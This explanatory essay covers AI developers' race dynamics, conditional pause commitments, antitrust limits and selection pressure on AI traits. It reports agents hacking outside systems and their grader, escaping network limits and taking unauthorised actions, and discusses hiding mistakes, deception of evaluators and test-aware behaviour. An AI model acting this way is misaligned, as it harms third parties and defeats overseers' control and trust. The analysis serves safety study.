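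These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could meet this condition when the danger is already high. It could also lower its safeguards further if its rivals were more careless.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause on 24 February 2026. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following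 them unilaterally". One executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competition to make the promise harmful, though it acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that governments had turned their attention to growth and competitiveness, and that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But laboratory trials were inconclusive, and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Future models might also need safeguards that no single company could put in place. The research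 organisation RAND described its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. The old promise may have been badly designed, but rivals who have seen a company rewrite one promise have less reason to rely on the next. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down in response to a promise only if they believe it.

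The new policy still contains some promises about delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors who have such a model, or soon will, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
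| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI itself has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

These promises closely resemble behavior in the race models. A leader that takes full precautions only while its lead is large behaves as Armstrong and colleagues would predict, and a developer that matches careful rivals does what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The table has no promise for a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the models. Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. Amodei says that American frontier companies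 are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise that requires a clear lead may seldom apply.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses after it

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down after their own models had attacked other people's computers.

In the more serious case, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them.

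Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the incident and early evidence that the unreleased Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

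At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, having stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally train models worked on safeguards, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

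OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them with tools, until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new precautions in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also monitors all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

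These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer dares to stop because another would overtake it. In 2023, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

One likely reason for the difference is that the developers were now partly at risk themselves. A company whose agents break into another firm's systems can expect lawsuits and angry regulators, and it has also learned that it doesn't control its own computers. Another possible reason is that both companies had incidents at around the same time, so each might have expected the other to slow down too. Both explanations fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. Amodei gives a further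 reason. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, whereas researchers can learn this from today's models.

The pauses were also short, one lasting eleven days and another several weeks. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". That same month, September, OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but because it was short of computing power rather than for safety, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

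### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, went further because no incident had forced it. The delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was partly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft, and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

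As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He hopes this would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project:

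| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with every new frontier model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60–90 days with every improved model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later |

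The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait does more because it applies repeatedly and keeps the company's best research tool out of use each time. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, and at two to three days each, it would take more than 120 such delays to gain one year.

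The delay was also meant to improve security, which the estimate leaves out. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay has some value even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

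### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei thinks that competition can also spread good practices. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost every time become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

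Safety frameworks are the best example of a safety practice spreading among competing AI companies. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and some companies later built filters similar to its own against requests for help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require companies to publish frameworks, including rivals that might never have chosen to do so.

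A more recent example is letting outside evaluators work inside a company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and OpenAI began its own pilot on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce alongside METR. But OpenAI had other reasons to do this, since it needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face incident and had in the meantime signed a White House accord that also called for outside evaluators.

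The order was different for pauses, which OpenAI disclosed first and Anthropic second. But Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, so this is weak evidence that either company copied the other. By 5 December, less than a week had passed since the November delay, which is too little time to judge whether rivals will follow.

Weaker promises may also spread from one company to another. OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on what rivals do in 2025, and Anthropic did something similar ten months later. Anthropic could have been responding to the same pressures as OpenAI rather than following it, but recruits and customers evidently didn't prevent either change.

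The practices that rivals copied most clearly also required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic found it could introduce its safeguards against biological misuse alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of the safeguards more capable models will need. Recruits may persuade a company to publish a framework or hire a safety team, but giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice.

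Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that Anthropic, by staying at the front of the race to raise rivals' standards, also pushes them to go faster. Amodei agrees that there is a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race so hard, especially since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

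### Critics, staff and investors

Some critics, including Lifland, want much more caution than Amodei. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly as practice for this kind of slowdown.

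Other critics doubt the warnings. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". He does have a financial interest in rules that hurt rivals, but the rules he proposes would also bind Anthropic, and the company's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The company's interest is a good reason to check its claims against evidence it didn't produce, such as the Hugging Face incident, which embarrassed OpenAI.

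Many people who work on these models are worried as well. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Siddiqui also mentions resignations at OpenAI. Some of the signers run these companies, yet they asked a government for help, which suggests they didn't expect the companies to slow down enough on their own.

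Financial incentives push in the opposite direction. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, and investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Its annual revenue had grown about tenfold each year for three years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Said to Postpone IPO to Just Before Midterms* reported that some investors suggested a value of $2 trillion ahead of Anthropic's November IPO. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect the company to keep growing very fast.

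Rivals can also change a company's priorities within days. In late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved staff to work on improving ChatGPT and image generation because Google's latest AI was doing well. Amodei responded that Anthropic doesn't have to do "any code reds", since it sells mainly to businesses (Drew, *Anthropic's CEO Says He Doesn't Do 'Code Reds'*).

The sales data from OpenRouter give some reason to doubt this. A model that loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, at a steady percentage rate, loses about 29% of it in the first six, so a developer whose next model arrived six weeks late could lose a good deal of business. Anthropic's large customers, with long contracts, would probably leave more slowly.

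Even so, Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. That is modest evidence that a company can show restraint even with public shareholders. A delay long enough for a rival to take the lead would be a better test.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Two developers that would both rather slow down than race could agree to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September.

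In the United States, such an agreement might be illegal under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds automatically, without considering the reasons. Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements to limit output this second way, and a joint pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

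The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and other developers should be notified, so that they can pause related work too. They would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead considers three ways to do this:

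- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, but nobody can rely on the others.
- The developers sign a formal agreement. A court could condemn it automatically.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still limits another company's output.

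The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, also help prove an illegal agreement.

A good motive might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once argued in the Supreme Court that competing on price would endanger public safety, and the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Felstead argues that fear of such a lawsuit may also deter developers from running safety tests together or sharing information.

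There are good reasons for competition law to scrutinize safety agreements between AI developers. If the leading developers all stopped releasing models, they would no longer need to compete by improving their products, and could perhaps charge more for existing ones. Felstead opposes a general exemption and suggests official guidance on which safety agreements are acceptable. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be simpler, because developers obeying it would not be conspiring, but in June he saw no sign of such a law.

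Competition law only partly excuses developers for not slowing down. It forbids agreements between them, but each may still slow down alone, watch its rivals, and speed up again if they don't follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is enough to sustain a slower pace when the danger to the developers is high.

A pause can work only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as quoted in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The company added that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead.

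Developers would also have to agree on what to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits in November based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower score means a better model. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests and has not yet proposed a threshold. A single number is easy to compare, but only if every developer measures it on the same text and none has trained on that text. Perplexity also measures capability, so two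 models with the same score could differ a great deal in how well they are aligned.

### What embedded evaluators could solve

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders with roughly the same access to a company as its employees. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

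Such evaluators could answer the question about Anthropic's November delay, because they could see whether a training run had started and what the researchers were doing instead. They could also help rivals who want to slow down without an agreement. This can fail if a developer takes too long to notice that its rival has sped up, and an evaluator with daily access might notice within weeks.

That would help only if the evaluators were free to tell others what they saw. Bank supervisors work for a public authority and have legal powers, while METR and the other evaluators work under arrangements with the companies. METR's reviews have shown that Anthropic can redact details that might help competitors, including the speed of its research. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need some of that information. Passing it between competitors could also raise legal questions.

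Embedded evaluators also can't check a developer that doesn't let them in. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so even perfect verification among American companies would not provide enough time without an international agreement.

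## How competition selects the traits of AI systems

Competition affects what AI systems are like as well as how fast developers build them. Customers keep some systems and drop others, and developers base new models on the ones that did well. This can make a trait common even if nobody wants it.

Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use hide their mistakes. Their users see fewer errors and renew more often, so the number of these agents grows 10% faster each month than the number of honest ones. After four years, about half of all agents hide their mistakes, although no customer or developer intended this. This is an example of *selection pressure*, a process that makes some traits more common because people copy, buy or keep the systems that have them.

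The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, new members must resemble the ones they came from, and some types must leave more copies than others. A population can meet these conditions without genes and without anyone intending the result.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced such a change in an experiment. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced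 it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for every token (a short piece of text) that they wrote, and had no fine for mistakes. In a third, there was no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. These are the averages over ten runs of each:

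| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents that wrote out their reasoning used more tokens and got more answers right. When tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round. Agents that gave brief answers lasted longer, so their prompts spread and accuracy collapsed, even though the market didn't charge or pay for accuracy. The agents can't have planned this, because nobody told them the payment rule or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

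Accuracy also rose in the control market, where replacement was random, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate, though with ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Some of the improvement to 94% may therefore not have come from the fines. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the control.

Real customers would soon stop paying for sums that were wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment is more relevant to traits that buyers don't check but that happen to come with something they pay for, such as speed or a low price. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link between length and accuracy that researchers already knew about, but other links could be much harder to foresee.

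### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that selection of this kind would make advanced AI systems selfish. His argument has six premises:

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armed forces and individuals will give them different goals and limits.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify, copy or imitate what already works.
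3. Some systems will spread more than others, for example because they are more useful or harder to switch off.
4. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others. The system doesn't need to intend this.
5. The conditions that produce altruism in nature won't protect humans. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but AI systems aren't our relatives, and very capable ones would gain little from our help.
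6. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to overcome people's efforts to select for safety.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

The argument depends mostly on the claims about selfishness and the strength of competition. The claims that AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates are hard to dispute, but they are also true of cars, which do not raise concerns about selfishness.

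Hendrycks illustrates the claim about selfishness with two agents. One has orders never to break the law, and the other has orders not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will sometimes do better. Whether it spreads depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns a company $10,000 and the authorities catch one case in 20, any fine above $200,000 makes the law-abiding agent the better investment. If they catch one case in 1,000, the fine has to exceed $10 million.

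Hendrycks treats the risk as a matter of degree. He expects selection to be intense if there are many different AI systems, they change quickly and competition is fierce. Governments and developers can influence all three conditions.

### A market in which machines make machines

Customers can refuse to buy a selfish machine if they can identify it. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study whether that is enough. In their model economy, machines use electricity to produce either goods for people or more machines. People can't rewrite a machine's software, but they decide how much electricity it gets. Each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes.

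A machine's software is a single number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, then turns the rest of its output into goods for people. People are best off if every machine makes exactly one replacement (*h* = 1). Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with *h* = 1.01, which make 1% more copies and slightly fewer goods.

If buyers can see each machine's software, prices can keep deviant machines from ever outgrowing normal ones. The copies made by a deviant machine sell for nothing, so its owner would lose money by giving it enough electricity to make more than one.

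If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The deviants then increase by 1% per generation. The only stable outcome is an economy of machines that make only machines, which leaves people with no goods.

Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the case between these two, in which buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. The reading can be wrong by up to *a* in either direction, so a normal machine can produce any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers treat everything in that range as normal, so they can identify a deviant only when its reading is above 1 + *a*, which requires an error close to the maximum.

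Even if people destroy all the copies of every deviant they identify, the number of deviants is multiplied in each generation by at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. The *h* is the copying advantage and the *G* is the chance of escaping detection.

Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to 1, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine with *h* = 1.01 has a copying advantage of 0.01. Its chance of exposure is half of 0.01 squared, or 0.00005, so the deviants still increase by almost 1% per generation. Halving the deviation halves the copying advantage but quarters the chance of exposure. For small enough deviations, the advantage therefore exceeds the penalty.

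More accurate readings make the deviations that can spread smaller, but they don't eliminate them:

| Largest possible error in the reading | Extra copies per machine | Chance of exposure | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005% | +1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2% | −1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02% | +0.08% |

Ely and Szentes prove that this happens however accurate the readings are, unless they are perfect. The only stable outcome is again the one in which people get nothing. In the market for bookkeeping agents discussed earlier, by contrast, an imperfect test could keep safe products on sale.

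### The assumptions behind this result

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which are far from how AI companies work now. The most important is that people can't correct the software. Developers do keep saved versions of their models, and a developer that made every new copy from a checked original would erase each deviation before it could spread. These assumptions better fit a future in which each generation of AI builds the next and nobody goes back to an earlier version.

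The result also requires errors to become gradually rarer as they approach their limit. If every error up to 0.05 were equally likely, a machine that made 0.01 extra copies would have a 10% chance of being identified, and one that made 0.001 extra copies would have a 1% chance. If people destroyed the copies of every deviant they identified, the expected penalty would be ten times the advantage in both cases, so deviants would die out.

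Buyers in the model are also very trusting, because they act only on readings that no normal machine could produce. If they instead rejected every machine with a reading in the top eighth of those from normal machines, they would reject 12.5% of normal machines and about 13.5% of those that make 0.001 extra copies. This assumes that larger errors in the readings are steadily rarer, up to a maximum of 0.05. The difference in rejection rates is much larger than the 0.1% copying advantage, so the machines that make extra copies would decline relative to normal ones.

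No single firm has a reason to be so strict. While deviants are rare, nearly every machine it rejected would be a good one, and most of the benefit of its strictness would go to others. This is a collective action problem, which a shared standard or a regulator could solve.

The theorem also gives no timetable. At 0.08% per generation, the deviants would need nearly 900 generations to double. People who noticed they were getting fewer goods would have a long time to respond, unless generations were very short.

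### Training AI to win over an audience

Developers also select traits much more directly, by training a model on whatever worked. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models are trained to beat a competitor. It used two small open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

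A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with a different persona for each, then chose between them. In one kind of training, the model learned to write more like the message that the majority preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each one:

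| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
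| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter with the second kind of training. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's largest rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60%, was about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but from a low starting point.

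The best-known figures from this work are misleading because some of them combine results from different models or kinds of training. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Both numbers are for Llama, but the training that increased deception by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in that training. The social media figures are paired correctly. The abstract published for ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, has the same mismatched pairs.

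These gains are also percentage points above a 50% win rate, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one.

With the correct pairs, the link between winning and harm is weaker than the abstract suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half after training on winning messages, but it won only 50.1% of its sales contests, so it gained almost nothing. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the harm came from competing for approval and how much from the extra training.

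The simulated customers also never received the product, so they couldn't return it or write a bad review, and the seller faced no penalty for a false claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about claims an audience can't check, such as many political claims, than about claims buyers can test, such as a camera's battery life. It is decent evidence that training on an audience's approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it.

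### The reply that people breed AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think it follows that AI will be selfish. Farm animals and dogs meet the same conditions, but people decide which of them reproduce and have favoured tame ones for thousands of years. On this view, AI is domesticated too, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release, and they can select for obedience.

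Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He establishes that AI meets the minimal conditions for selection, which breeding also meets, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody is choosing. Competition between companies doesn't make selection blind, because customers, regulators and courts still decide what succeeds. They point out that aviation became safer while airlines competed.

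Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that people in a competitive market mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little in practice. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much freedom people have to select other traits. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment supports Hendrycks, since a simple payment rule produced agents that were bad at arithmetic without anybody choosing them for it. But the wide gap between models in Gray Swan's cheating tests suggests that developers who try can remove much of a bad trait and still sell a leading model.

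*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and adds that if people select AI for being useful to them, the result should be a submissive or sycophantic AI rather than a dominant one. The main danger would then be that it confirms people's unrealistic beliefs. This fits the evidence that many users prefer flattery, and it means that an AI can have the traits people selected for and still be harmful if they chose poorly.

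Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an AI system bred to obey its owner could likewise be very dangerous to everyone else.

Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", though Darwin was arguing that nature could achieve much more than breeders. They reply that farmers bred animals and crops successfully for centuries without understanding genes. But breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. A farmer who grows a poisonous potato finds out quickly, but a developer may take a long time to discover that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

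Boudry and Friederich consider whether an intelligent AI might hide its selfishness to pass selection. They object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when the argument from natural selection was supposed to explain how it became so. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding, and they see no good reason to expect that.

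Their reply answers an account in which selfishness comes first, but deception can also spread without a selfish motive. In the example at the start of this section, the agents that hide their mistakes spread because their users can't see what is wrong, whether or not the agents want anything.

### AI that reproduces without supervision

An animal that escapes from its owners and chooses its own mates has gone *feral*, and natural selection acts on it again. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect selfish and dominant AI systems to emerge if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

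Domestication may not completely remove an old instinct. In a popular version of the argument, published by Human Progress, Boudry notes that dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. He wants AI systems to have no instinct for self-preservation at all, so that they never resist being switched off.

Even among AI systems that reproduce freely, selection might not remove all helpful behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which an aligned AI spends some of its resources on serving humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. When the environment is risky, a mix of the two can grow faster in the long run than either alone, just as an investor may do better with a mix of assets. This is only modestly reassuring, because the mix includes AI systems that do nothing for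 people, and under some conditions selection favours a population with no aligned AI at all.

### What current training does to the domestication reply

Modern training gives developers more control than breeding gives farmers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can write down the behaviour they want, train for it, test the result and go back to an earlier version if they don't like it, while a farmer has to wait for a suitable animal to be born. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of releasing an update that made the model flatter users.

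Training a model for high scores favours whatever raises the score, including flattery or cheating that the developer didn't want. A model goes through an enormous number of scored attempts before anyone buys it, so a small error in the scoring can have a large effect.

A developer chooses the scoring method deliberately but can't foresee everything it will reward. Boudry and Friederich are right that this kind of selection needn't produce an instinct to dominate, but it can still produce systems that are good at appearing to do what their trainers want.

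### When AI helps to build AI

Boudry and Friederich argued that AI was still domesticated, noting that GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 by itself. People still decide which models to train and release. Anthropic, for example, decided to delay its next model. But AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, including code for building new models, so it helps to produce its own successors.

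*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a later stage, in which AI systems design their own successors. Humans can't control which successors a system proposes, but they decide how much computing power each one gets, and this amount is the successor's *fitness*. Unlike an animal's offspring, a successor can be completely different from its parent.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A system could keep designing worse successors until its line died out. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy makes only exact copies, so good designs survive even if their other successors are worse.

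High fitness means only that humans have given a system a lot of computing power. Suppose they allocate it according to a score, and a system can earn up to 10 points for real ability and up to 3 for misleading its evaluators. A system then needs both ability and deception to reach the highest possible score of 13. Harris shows that if the two can vary independently and their points add up, evolution will bring both to their maximum. This happens even though humans keep full control over which systems get resources.

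Harris assumes that deception adds to fitness, which is true only if evaluators rarely catch it. In the same example, suppose a deceptive system loses its whole score when caught. An honest system of equal ability scores 10, so the deceptive one scores higher on average only if evaluators catch it less than about 23% of the time. Above that rate, selection would favour honesty. Evaluators who use other AI systems to judge the candidates would also need to know that those judges are honest.

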